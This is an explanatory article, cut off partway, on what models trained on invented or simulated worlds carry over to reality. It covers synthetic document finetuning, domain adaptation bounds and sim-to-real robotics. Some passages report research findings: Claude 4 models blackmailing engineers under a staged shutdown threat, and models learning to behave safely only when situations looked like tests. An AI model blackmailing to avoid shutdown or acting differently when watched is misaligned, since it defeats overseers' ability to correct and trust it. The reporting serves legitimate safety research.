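# What a model raised on a counterfactual world carries over when deployed in reality

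## What does it mean to raise a model on a counterfactual world?

A machine-learning model gets its abilities from examples that together depict a world. Developers usually want this to be the world in which people will use the model, but sometimes the examples come from a physics simulator with simplified friction, a library that stops in 1930, or a stack of reports about a discovery nobody made. A *counterfactual world* is a world depicted by training examples that differs from the one in which people use the model. Researchers who train models this way want to know which abilities, beliefs and habits carry over to real inputs, and which fail or backfire.

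In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) built a small counterfactual world. In it, a researcher named Elena Marconi discovered in 2018 that financial traders unconsciously place their orders at prices matching ratios from the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ..., where each number is the sum of the two before it). Both the researcher and the discovery are invented. A language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated the discovery as fact, and the team trained Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, on those documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

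The study's test set included a question like one a user might send, from someone on a university committee redesigning a Master of Finance degree. It asked whether students should take more cognitive psychology and neuroscience or more quantitative methods, and didn't mention Fibonacci. The model recommended psychology and neuroscience, citing Marconi's research, brain scans at Stanford and a Swiss hedge fund whose predictions had improved by 23%, all of which came from the invented world. It had used a claim from documents about markets to give curriculum advice to a reader in the real world, where the claim is false.

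### How a language model is built

A language model is a network with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. In *pretraining*, the network adjusts its weights to predict each next token in an enormous corpus, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Arcee's Trinity Large, for example, was pretrained on 17 trillion tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and has no settled character. *Midtraining* keeps the same prediction task but uses a narrower selection of documents. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant, typically through example conversations followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. *Finetuning* means any further training of a model that has already learned from a larger corpus. Slocum and colleagues used *synthetic document finetuning*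 (SDF), which is finetuning on machine-written documents that all take some chosen claim or character for granted.

Invented documents can be added at any of these stages. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, argue that the faithful method is to mix them into pretraining or midtraining and run post-training afterwards, so that the model learns to be an assistant with the invented world already in place. But every change to the documents then requires repeating all of post-training before anyone can measure the effect. Common practice is therefore to train the finished assistant on the documents, which avoids the repetition but does some damage, including *reality drift*, a tendency to start treating unrelated made-up things as real.

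In most of the experiments, the model learned from real text, was trained to be an assistant, and only then read about the invented world. This is a loose sense of "raised", which limits how much we can conclude from these experiments, because the order of reading seems to matter. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gave models different documents about how an AI should behave, then finetuned them identically. The models could end up with different values depending on which documents they had read.

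A model raised on a counterfactual world may carry over *dispositions*, which are stable tendencies to act, answer or judge in a certain way across many inputs. They include abilities (writing a working program), beliefs (treating 350°F as the right temperature for a cake), values (putting honesty before a sale) and habits of action (checking an invoice before paying it). It is far from obvious, though, that a language model has beliefs. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) leave that question open and loosely define believing a fact as behaving consistently with it in a wide range of contexts. On that definition a belief is a disposition, and researchers can test for it as they would for a skill.

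The requirement of many inputs matters because a single answer can give a misleading picture of what a model learned from its training documents. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic, on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model then used the false law to solve physics problems, but when it was shown descriptions of both laws and asked to reason about which was more likely, it picked the true one.

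### From invented sequences to altered libraries

Counterfactual training varies mainly in how much of the real world is left in the data. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) left almost none in *Learning to Learn a Language*. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 150 billion tokens of output from small random programs, using a new program for every sequence, so the model never saw any human language. When the model was given a long stretch of Wikipedia with its weights frozen, it still got steadily better at predicting the next byte as the text went on, in each of six languages. Some skill at picking up patterns therefore carried over. Nothing else could, because a corpus like this contains no facts and so can't teach the model anything false about the world.

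Other researchers keep a real language and invent the content. *TF3-RO-50M* (2026) describes a tiny Romanian model, with about 52 million parameters, that was trained from scratch on about a billion tokens of machine-written moral fables.

Unlike a text, a simulator responds to what the model does. Roboticists have long used physics simulators, and developers of language-model agents, which browse websites or operate software, now have an equivalent. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) surveys work that trains the agent on interactions fabricated by another model instead of in the real environment. On a web-browsing test, an agent produced by one of these systems, WebSynthesis, matched a baseline that had a comparable amount of training in the real environment. Simulator builders generally want an accurate copy of the real environment, so the simulated world is counterfactual by accident,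 wherever the copy is wrong.

Models trained only on historical text learn about the real world as it was at an earlier date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, the largest such *vintage language model* they knew of. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares it with several others, the smallest with 340 million parameters and the earliest with a cutoff of 1875. These are the closest we have to large models raised from the start in another world. But that world is our own past, and most of what was true then, such as arithmetic, anatomy and English grammar, is still true.

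For the largest models trained on a counterfactual world so far, the invented documents were added to a mostly real corpus. Nutter and colleagues applied SDF to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, and Anthropic uses machine-written documents in aligning its Claude models. A larger share of invented text does not always have a stronger effect. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) wrote web-style documents about invented events and trained models on a mix of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. At 50% and 100% fiction, the models appeared only to memorize the documents word for word and showed no sign of learning facts they could use elsewhere. Slocum and colleagues also used 50%, but the belief they instilled spread into the model's curriculum advice. Repetition is the most likely reason for the difference, though neither study tests this directly.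 Kirchenbauer and colleagues cycled through a fixed set of documents, which repeat sooner when they fill more of each batch, whereas Slocum and colleagues had 40,000 varied documents about a single claim.

Apparently no one has trained a large, general-purpose language model wholly on an invented world. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich wrote in October 2026 that every earlier language model, however synthetic its curriculum, had learned from natural language. Their claim doesn't rule out a large model trained on plain English about an invented planet, but no published example seems to fit that description. *It's All Training* (2026) uses the phrase "fully synthetic" in its subtitle to describe a way of training language models, but synthetic text isn't necessarily counterfactual. Whether text is counterfactual depends on which world it describes, not on who or what wrote it, since a machine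 can write trillions of tokens about the real world.

There is also a practical problem, because the only affordable way to write a corpus of that size is to use another language model, which learned from real text. The worlds it invents therefore keep features of the real one. For example, the fox in a machine-written fable talks, but it still gets hungry and is still smaller than the bear. So the evidence on large models comes from models that have learned a great deal about the real world and have also been given false or outdated information.

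### Transfer, break and invert

Researchers call a model's training conditions the *source* and its deployment conditions the *target*. An input unlike anything in the source is *out of distribution*. Three things can happen to a disposition when a model moves from source to target, and an imaginary assistant can illustrate all three.

Suppose the assistant handles refunds for an online shop, and it learned the job from a corpus in which strangers never lie but do make mistakes, such as mistyping order numbers or mixing up parcels. It has learned to take strangers at their word. It has also learned to check vague requests, where mistakes are likely, and to approve fully detailed ones without checking, because in the corpus those came from honest and careful customers.

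The shop now deploys the assistant with real customers. A customer correctly reports that a kettle arrived cracked, and the assistant believes the customer and issues a refund. This is *transfer*, meaning that the disposition persists on real inputs. It would also be transfer if a liar sent the same message and got the same refund, so transfer doesn't show that the assistant can spot liars. A tendency can transfer whether or not its effects are good. When Llama cited Elena Marconi to the finance committee, the experiment succeeded even though the committee got bad advice.

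Next, two people write in about one order. Each claims to be the buyer and accuses the other of stealing the account. The assistant has no concept of identity theft, and its habit of believing strangers doesn't help because it cannot believe both. It might pay whoever wrote last, pay both, or ask for a photograph of the kettle, and a small change in wording might change which it does. This is a *break*, where the disposition disappears and the model's behavior depends on things that a corpus of honest strangers did not determine.

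When a trained disposition fails, a real model may fall back on something it learned earlier rather than become erratic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) offer this kind of explanation for why some of Anthropic's Claude 4 models blackmailed engineers in staged tests. Nearly all of the relevant safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, while the tests had the model acting on its own with software tools. The researchers think that in situations the training didn't cover, the model reverted to what pretraining had led it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. In one of their tests, the rate of bad behaviour was much higher when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

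Suppose that in the real world, refund requests with complete paperwork come mostly from thieves, since honest people rarely have their records in such good order. A thief with a stolen customer record sends the shop a request that includes the order number, the address, the card digits and a photograph, all without being asked. The assistant approves it, then questions an honest customer who has lost the receipt. It had learned to check hardest where trouble was likely, but now it checks least there. A disposition *inverts* when it turns into its opposite in this way.

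The assistant still approves complete requests, exactly as it did in training, so one could object that this is a case of transfer. That is true of the narrow rule, but because the rule transferred, the wider disposition it used to serve inverted. The objection also applies well beyond this toy example, so a claim that a trait "carried over" is incomplete unless it specifies which trait was measured and at what level. Inversion is also probably the outcome that does the most damage before anyone notices, because an inverted assistant keeps working smoothly, while a broken one gives odd answers that draw complaints.

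### Why the question matters now

Developers are running short of human-written text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes frontier pretraining as now limited by data rather than computing power, and presents machine-written text as a practical response. In its experiments with a 400-million-parameter model, generating text from a limited human corpus gave the equivalent of about five times as much unique data as repeating the corpus did. Developers already use synthetic text at full scale. DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the Trinity corpus, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. Rephrased pages are meant to describe the real world and mostly do, so training on them is very different from training on fables. But if a rephrasing model made the same small error across millions of pages, those pages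 would describe a counterfactual world that nobody had designed.

Some developers also deliberately train models on fiction. Kutasov and colleagues report that training a model on openly fictional stories about well-behaved AIs before post-training made it less likely to misbehave in tests. A company that does this is relying on a disposition learned from stories to carry over to real work, so it would want to know whether the disposition might fail there.

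The tests raise the same problem, because the blackmail took place in an invented scenario, with invented engineers and an invented threat of shutdown. Testers invent scenarios because waiting for a real emergency is impractical, and they treat the result as a forecast of how the model would behave in real companies. If Kutasov and colleagues are right that the model took the prompt for the opening of a story, the test partly measured the model's idea of how such stories go. The test alone cannot show how much that idea would influence the model in a real company.

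## When can something learned in one world work in another at all?

A staged test, a simulator and a stack of invented documents all raise the same mathematical problem: how to predict a model's performance in the target world from its performance in the source world. *Domain adaptation theory* studies this mostly for simple models that sort inputs into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email. Its central results date from around 2010 and are fairly discouraging. Transfer always depends on some relationship between the two worlds, and data from the source can't show whether that relationship holds.

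### Two ways a world can change

Suppose a company trains a classifier to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, using an invented field guide, and then sells it to people who pick real mushrooms. Let X be the input and Y the right answer. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes, but the right answer for each input, given by P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, the guide might cover mostly forest species while the customers pick mostly in meadows. Under *concept shift*, P(Y | X) itself changes, as when mushrooms with bright caps are poisonous in the guide but usually edible in reality. The documents about Elena Marconi produced concept shift, because a question about how traders choose their prices has a different right answer in that world than in ours.

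The same change can be covariate shift or concept shift, depending on what the model can observe. Two mushroom species might have the same bright cap but different smells, with the poisonous one common in the guide and the harmless one common in the woods. A model that receives a description of the smell faces covariate shift, since each combination of cap and smell has the same answer in both places. A model that receives only a photograph faces concept shift, since the likely answer for the same cap differs between the two. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) applies this idea to language models. It points out that the usual corrections for a changed world handle only the part of the change in the observed variables. Its method instead assumes a strength for the unobserved part and computes how badly the model could then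 perform. Training with these worst-case figures gave better results on the target than the standard corrections.

### A limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how often a rule learned in the source can be wrong in the target:

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½d + λ

Here h is any rule the learner could have chosen, and err_S(h) and err_T(h) are the shares of source and target inputs, respectively, that it gets wrong. λ is the lowest sum of these two errors that any such rule achieves. A large λ means that no single rule does well in both worlds.

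The term d measures how far apart the source and target inputs are, but only in ways that matter to the available rules. Any two rules disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The largest difference between those two fractions, across all pairs of rules, is ½d. Counting disagreements doesn't require right answers, so the company could estimate d from unlabeled photographs of real mushrooms, with a sampling error that shrinks as it collects more. It can't estimate λ that way, because λ includes errors on target inputs.

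The classifier can now choose between two rules. Rule A judges mushrooms by cap color and errs 5% of the time in the invented world and 90% of the time in reality. Rule B judges by the gills and errs 20% of the time in both. With only two possible answers, the rules disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If their errors are independent, that happens in 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 23% of cases in the invented world and 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 74% of cases in reality, so ½d is 0.51. The combined error is 0.95 for rule A and 0.40 for rule B, so λ is 0.40.

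| Rule | Error in the invented world | Error in reality | Limit on error in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (cap color) | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 + 0.51 + 0.40 = 0.96 |
| B (gills) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.51 + 0.40 = 1.11 |

Training uses only data from the invented world, so it selects rule A. In the woods, the app's judgment is then inverted. It is wrong nine times out of ten, where random guessing would be wrong about half the time, so a customer would be much safer doing the opposite of what it recommends.

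The limit for rule A is close to its true error. The limit for rule B exceeds 1, which makes it useless as a limit, even though B is the rule that transfers well. The formula always ranks rules by their source error, as training does, because ½d and λ are the same for every rule. The company can use it to see that something may go wrong, but not to decide which rule to prefer.

The proof is mostly counting. If rule A misclassifies a real mushroom, then either rule B misclassifies it too or the rules disagree about it, so A's error is at most 0.20 + 0.74 = 0.94. The 0.74 is the source disagreement rate of 0.23 plus the change of 0.51. In the source, the rules can disagree only where at least one of them errs, so the proof replaces 0.23 with 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, which raises the bound to 0.96. The proof assumes nothing about how the worlds resemble each other, so the result holds for any pair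 of worlds but is often too loose to use.

Labeling even a few real mushrooms helps a great deal. Ben-David and colleagues also analyze training on a weighted mix of source and target errors. If real mushrooms carry a weight of α, rule A's weighted error is 0.05 + 0.85α, while rule B's stays at 0.20. Rule B has the lower error once α passes about 18%, provided that the company has labeled enough real mushrooms to measure the errors reliably. Adding pages to the invented field guide would not shift the choice to rule B.

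### Similar inputs are not enough

Transfer can fail even when the inputs look alike and the correct answer for each input never changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the inputs are closely spaced points on a line, and each available rule cuts the line somewhere and answers 1 on the left and 0 on the right. The source contains only odd-numbered points, for which the correct answer is always 0, and the target contains only even-numbered points, for which it is always 1. These rules can barely separate the two sets of inputs, and each world has a perfect rule of its own. Yet the best rule for the source fails on nearly every target point, because λ, the lowest total error that any single rule can achieve across the two worlds, is close to 1.

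The theorems generalize this example. Even if every input keeps the same answer in both worlds, a small d alone or a small λ alone does not guarantee transfer. A small d and a small λ together do guarantee it, whether or not any answers change. These results hold for every learning method that has labeled source data and unlabeled target data. The proof constructs two target worlds with identical inputs and opposite answers. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so its error rates in the two worlds add up to 1, and it must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

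The assumption that answers stay unchanged helps little because it only concerns inputs that occur in both worlds, and in a large space of inputs almost none do. A customer's message to the refund assistant, for example, will rarely match a training message word for word. The assistant therefore has to treat the right messages as similar, and the assumption doesn't guarantee that it will.

Unlabeled target data can even make things worse. A common technique gives more weight to the source examples that most resemble the target. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues describe two tasks that look identical to the learner. In one, reweighting cuts the error from 100% to almost nothing, and in the other it does the reverse. A later paper by Ben-David and Urner, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, gives a somewhat more hopeful result. Even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples a learner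 needs grows without limit as the space of inputs grows, but most of them can be unlabeled target examples, which are usually easy to collect.

Designers of neural networks have tried to reduce d directly by training the network to represent source and target inputs the same way internally. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example where a network meets this objective perfectly and its target error is still arbitrarily bad. In the mushroom case, the network could represent real poisonous mushrooms the way it represents the guide's edible ones, and real edible mushrooms the way it represents the guide's poisonous ones. The two sets of representations would match, but the network would misclassify every mushroom in the woods.

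Another approach, *invariant prediction*, uses labeled data from several environments and keeps only the relationships that hold in all of them. If the company had field guides from three invented countries, each with a different link between cap color and poison, rule A's error would vary from guide to guide. Rule B's would stay near 20%, which would give the company a reason to choose it. But this works only if the guides differ from one another in the same respect that reality differs from them. If bright caps were poisonous in all three guides, rule A would still look best. Domain randomization, in which roboticists vary a simulator's settings widely, relies on a similar assumption.

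### Equal in training, different in use

In the mushroom example, the training data favor the wrong rule. Similarly, a real network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Using the ink improved the network's score because it reflected the doctors' judgment, but patients whom no doctor has examined don't have these markings.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the ink case and contrast it with another kind of failure. A training process is *underspecified* when it could produce many models that score equally well on held-out source data but differ elsewhere. If the gill rule also erred only 5% of the time in the field guide, the data would favor neither rule. The choice might then depend on the random seed, an arbitrary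 number that sets values such as the network's starting weights.

The team looked for this problem in production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They trained copies that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the seed, and confirmed that the copies scored about the same on ordinary tests. They then gave the copies stress tests, such as images from a different source or results broken down by patient group. In every application, some copies diverged on the stress tests. If the data had simply favored a bad rule, all the copies should have failed in the same way.

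This suggests training several copies and checking whether they disagree on target inputs. Disagreement would reveal a break before anyone had labeled any of those inputs. Agreement would be much weaker evidence that there is no break, because every copy of the mushroom classifier would rely on cap color.

Large language models may have this problem too, though some evidence suggests that their training is fairly stable. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports 45 new pretraining runs on models of up to 410 million parameters, with highly consistent behavior across seeds and a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports that copies of a model first grow more alike in their predictions and then diverge. Only the larger models later converge again. Copies agree sooner and more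 reliably on common words and grammatical words than on rare words and content words. This is slightly worrying because an invented world differs from the real one mainly in its names and facts rather than its grammar.

Later training can leave much more to chance. For the toy project *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter chat model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, and let the model grade its own answers with no criteria. The runs produced very different characters, including a party loyalist and a "Guardian Angel of China". This case is extreme because the training had almost no external standard, but training with a standard can also leave room for bad behavior. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models in four controlled environments learned hidden shortcuts, such as appearing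 safe only in situations that looked like tests. In some cases their ordinary scores held steady or improved while the shortcut spread, so the scores alone would not have revealed it.

### What broad pretraining changes

A mushroom classifier trained on only one field guide is a poor stand-in for a language model that has also been trained on thousands of real ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of tools for monitoring Google's models, notes that broad pretraining has generally made models more robust to unfamiliar inputs, though long documents and long conversations still cause trouble. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, argues that broad pretraining makes the question of transfer more precise without removing it, because the target data never quite matches the training mixture.

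The 2010 formula gives almost no numerical guidance for such models. A more flexible network can represent more rules, so a good compromise rule is more likely to be among them, and λ falls. But d rises because there are more pairs of rules to compare. If a network can reliably tell invented documents from real ones, it can probably also represent two rules that agree on all the invented documents and disagree on all the real ones. In that case ½d is 1, and the formula sets no limit on any rule's error. Recent theory therefore tends to address narrower questions.

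*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) studies how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. It shows that the error on a new mix of tasks is at most the error on the training mix multiplied by the largest ratio between how common a task is in use and how common it was in training. If that ratio is 50, the error can be up to 50 times the training error, and if a task never came up in training, the result sets no limit. Training on a wider spread of unusual tasks reduces the ratio but lowers accuracy on the usual ones. By this reasoning, a corpus about one narrow invented world is a risky preparation for reality, even if everything in it is true.

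Finetuning a model on new material can also make it forget what it learned before. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026) concludes that finetuning on slightly different data can improve performance on the original data, while finetuning on very different data causes forgetting. In experiments with BERT, a small, older language model, forgetting rose steadily with the size of the change in the data for government documents, telephone conversations and magazine articles, but stayed about level for travel writing. In synthetic document finetuning, the model starts with real text, so it risks forgetting what it knows about the real world. If the result extends to modern chat models, which is far from certain, training on a mildly false world should damage that knowledge less than training on a bizarre one.

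### An agent has no single error rate

All of these limits on error assume that each input has a right answer and that someone can count the wrong ones. That is true of the mushroom example, but not of the refund assistant's tendency to take strangers at their word. The same tendency might affect refunds, password resets and letters from suppliers, with different consequences in each case, and the "error rate" would depend on how someone weighted those cases. When OpenAI trained models on realistic scenarios meant to instill beneficial traits, it tested them on dozens of benchmarks, and the gains extended beyond the domains used in training. Dozens of scores are better evidence of a disposition than one, but each benchmark is a separate target with its own d and λ.

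An agent also influences which inputs it receives. Once thieves learn that the assistant approves complete paperwork, they'll send more of it. The 2010 theory doesn't account for this, because it holds the target fixed whichever rule the learner picks.

Some researchers now study traits directly instead of errors. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe natural selection, to track how common a trait becomes during reinforcement learning. In tests on small language models, traits that went along with high reward spread, whether or not they caused it, and a trait that no response displayed could not spread. *Physics of RL*, a forum post built on a toy model, suggests that variety may not solve the problem. Varied environments favor whatever works in all of them, which could be a good general rule or the habit of working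 out what earns reward and doing that.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer can predict what an agent will do in a new environment from its behaviour in an old one. They assume that the agent acts on a *world model*, an internal account of what causes what, which correctly predicts the effects of its actions in training. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. In training, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI prefers treatment 1. The hospital then deploys the AI on patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure fixed.

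The paper gives two world models that fit the training data perfectly. In one, treatment 1 will work for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%, so the AI's preference for treatment 1 transfers, while in the other, treatment 1 will work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%, so the preference inverts. An observer who has seen only the AI's behavior in training can't tell which model the AI has.

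Bellot and colleagues prove that watching an agent in several environments narrows what it might do in a new one. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, its past behavior doesn't rule out any decision. Their predictions also require some knowledge of what the agent is trying to achieve. If its real goal could be related in any way to the one its developers measured, then even a precisely described change leaves every decision possible.

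## How do robots trained in simulation come to work in the real world?

Robots offer some of the clearest evidence on what carries over from an artificial world, because engineers routinely train them in simulators and can quickly see whether the result works. Practice on real hardware is slow and breaks things, while a simulator can run thousands of copies of a robot at once, faster than real time. In the simulator, the robot learns a *policy*, a rule that turns sensor readings into actions and is usually a neural network. Bellot and colleagues showed that we can predict very little about an agent in a new environment unless we know how that environment differs from the old one. Roboticists are fairly well placed to make such predictions, since they know many of the ways their simulators are wrong and can measure some of the others.

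### The reality gap

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the *reality gap* as the difference between the simulated and real environments, and divides it into many smaller gaps. Most simulators treat a robot's parts as perfectly rigid, although real ones bend and vibrate. They also simplify contact and friction, let motors respond instantly, and rarely include a battery that weakens under load. Simulated camera images often lack lens flare and other distortions. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), careful modeling can often correct errors in the simulated robot's shape and joint limits, but errors involving motor delay, gear slack, friction and deformation are harder to fix because simulators capture these effects only partially.

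Reinforcement learning can make these errors more harmful, because it rewards anything that scores well in the simulator, including tricks that depend on faulty physics. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) describes agents that learned to take shortcuts through simulated buildings by sliding along the walls. A real robot tends to stop when it hits a wall, so if the habit carries over, it delays the robot instead of speeding it up. This is an inversion like the refund assistant's.

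Small errors also accumulate, since each action affects what the robot senses next. The simulator's test for success may be wrong too. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a simulator that counts a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even if the part would not hold in a real fixture.

A policy trained in an inaccurate simulator can still work well in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the *performance gap*, the difference between how well a policy does in simulation and in reality. Roboticists mainly want to close the performance gap, which they can do by correcting the simulator or by training a policy that tolerates its errors.

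### Measuring the real robot

Engineers can correct a simulator by sending the same commands to the real and simulated robots, comparing the movements, and adjusting settings such as mass and friction until the two match. This is called *system identification*. Sometimes the comparison shows that the simulator is missing a mechanism. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI found that the last two joints of a simulated finger bent by roughly equal amounts, while in the real hand one bent before the other, as in a human finger. They added a simulated tendon and pulleys, which, together with other calibration, improved performance significantly.

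If engineers can't work out what the simulator is missing, they can train another network to predict its errors and correct for them. But measurement is slow, some properties are hard to measure, and others change as parts heat up or wear out.

### Varying the simulator

In *domain randomization*, engineers train the policy under many different simulator settings instead of trying to find the right ones. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, hoped that with enough variety the real world would look to the model like "just another variation".

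Researchers trained networks to locate objects on a table from a single camera image, using only crude computer graphics. Each training image had new lighting, a slightly different camera position, up to ten irrelevant objects, and random colors, gradients or checkerboards on every surface. They then tested the networks on 480 real photographs of eight geometric shapes. The average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. That was accurate enough for a real robot to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, many of them in heavy clutter. In 9 of 10 attempts, the robot also picked up a can of Spam from among groceries that had never appeared in training.

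Handling an object is much harder than locating it. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a five-fingered robot hand at OpenAI to turn a block through a series of requested orientations. They varied the block's size by 5% in either direction, friction by 30% and masses by 50%. They also added delays, slack in the motors and small random pushes, and they didn't use the hand's touch sensors, which would have been hard to simulate.

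A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took too long over a rotation or completed 50 in a row. The policy trained with variation completed a median of 50 rotations in simulation and 13 over ten trials on the real hand, where individual results ranged from 1 to 50. On the real hand, a policy trained without any variation had a median of 0, and one trained with every variation except physics had a median of 2. The team alternated between these policies on the same hand, so wear on the hand is unlikely to explain the difference. With variation, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated practice to reach a level that took about 3 years without it.

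### Learning the current physics on the job

The hand's policy had a memory, so it could use the first few seconds of a trial to adapt to the block it was holding. After five seconds of simulated handling, the researchers could tell from the memory, with 80% accuracy, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. Policies without memory reached medians of only 3 and 3.5 on the real hand. This comparison is weaker than the one for variation, because the team tested the policies at different times and repairs often changed the hand in between.

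Akkaya and colleagues later reran the 2018 policy on the modified hand, and its average fell from 18.8 rotations to 4.0. They then automated the choice of how widely to vary each simulator setting. Training began with a single calibrated simulator, and the program widened a setting's range when the policy did well at the edge of it and narrowed the range when the policy did badly there. By the end, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s², compared with a real value of about 9.8. With the same training time, policies trained with the automated method averaged 13.3 rotations on the real hand, while those trained with manually chosen ranges averaged 2.7. A much longer run of the automated method reached 32.0.

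The team also used this method to train the hand on a Rubik's cube. An ordinary program worked out the moves, and the policy had to carry them out without dropping the cube. In ten trials with sensors inside the cube to track its faces, the best policy got through at least half of a full scramble six times and all of it twice. With cameras alone, the policy got halfway twice and never finished.

In simulation, the policy's first turn of the whole cube took about 5.6 seconds, and later ones took about 4. When the researchers wiped its memory in the middle of a trial, it slowed down and then sped up again. This is strong evidence that the policy was inferring the current physics as it went. Other roboticists explicitly train policies to do this. In *rapid motor adaptation*, a network learns to summarize the simulator's hidden settings, and the policy adjusts its actions to the inferred summary.

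### Why variation works

The theory of transfer usually treats the training conditions as fixed, but roboticists can widen them until they include the real ones. Suppose they train a walking robot on simulated floors with friction spread evenly from 0.2 to 1.2, and a customer's floors all lie between 0.5 and 0.6. Floors in the customer's range make up a tenth of the training runs. If the robot fell in 1% of all training runs, it would fall in at most 10% of real ones, even if every training fall happened on floors like the customer's. There would be no such limit if the customer's floors had a friction of 0.1, because the training didn't include floors that slippery.

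This argument assumes the simulator is right about everything except friction. Its limit also becomes useless when many settings vary at once. If ten settings vary and the real values fill a tenth of each range, conditions like the customer's make up one ten-billionth of the training. In practice, policies do far better than this limit suggests, presumably because a similar way of walking works across most of the range.

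Memory helps a policy handle differences in friction, which plays the same role here as smell did in the mushroom example. A slippery block and a rough one can look identical but need different grips, so a policy given only the current observation may face concept shift. If the policy also has a record of how the block has just moved, it can tell the two apart, and the change is closer to covariate shift.

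Simulated training images don't have to cover every aspect of how the real world looks. Tobin and colleagues' graphics never looked like a real table. But they randomized each object's color and pattern, so neither helped the network find the object. It had to rely on shape and size, which were the same in simulation and reality.

A network can fail completely without this kind of variation. Akkaya and colleagues trained a vision model for the Rubik's cube with and without it. Without it, the model's estimates of the cube's orientation were off by about 4° in simulation and 129° on real images, no better than random guessing (about 126° on average). With variation, the errors were 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° on real images.

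### Where variation fails

Varying the simulation protects a policy only against the kinds of differences that someone chose to include. When Tobin and colleagues left irrelevant objects out of the training images, the error on real images containing such objects rose from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm, although the network still did well when the target was alone on the table. In Andrychowicz and colleagues' experiments with a robot hand, the block sometimes caught on a screw hole that the simulator didn't include. The hand also managed only a few rotations of a ball, perhaps because the team had not varied any of the settings for rolling.

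Ordinary simulator scores may not reveal that a policy will fail on a real robot. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without variation survived 95% of runs in one simulated test, about as many as the policies trained with variation. On the real bicycle, policies trained without variation caused strong vibrations and an immediate fall.

Too much variation can make a policy overcautious, because it favors actions that are safe under every setting, even when the real robot would allow faster or more precise ones. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three ranges of variation for a walking humanoid. The error in forward speed was lowest with a tuned range (0.20 m/s), higher with a wider one (0.27 m/s) and highest with a narrower one (0.35 m/s). *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement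 Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) reports that narrow variation often helps and that broadening it further can reduce the gains.

The robot hand's best policy seems to be an exception, since it was trained with the widest ranges. It could adapt to each setting instead of settling on one cautious compromise because it had a memory, a gradual increase in difficulty and months of training. For tasks that need precision, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the robot as accurately as practical and then varying only what remains uncertain. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) points out that caution is still worth its drawbacks when the target is unknown and failure is expensive.

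### Half an hour of real practice

When real conditions fall outside the simulated range, the robot can train further in the real world. But a little of this training can destroy what it learned in simulation. *Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek et al., 2026) avoids this by retraining only one part of the system.

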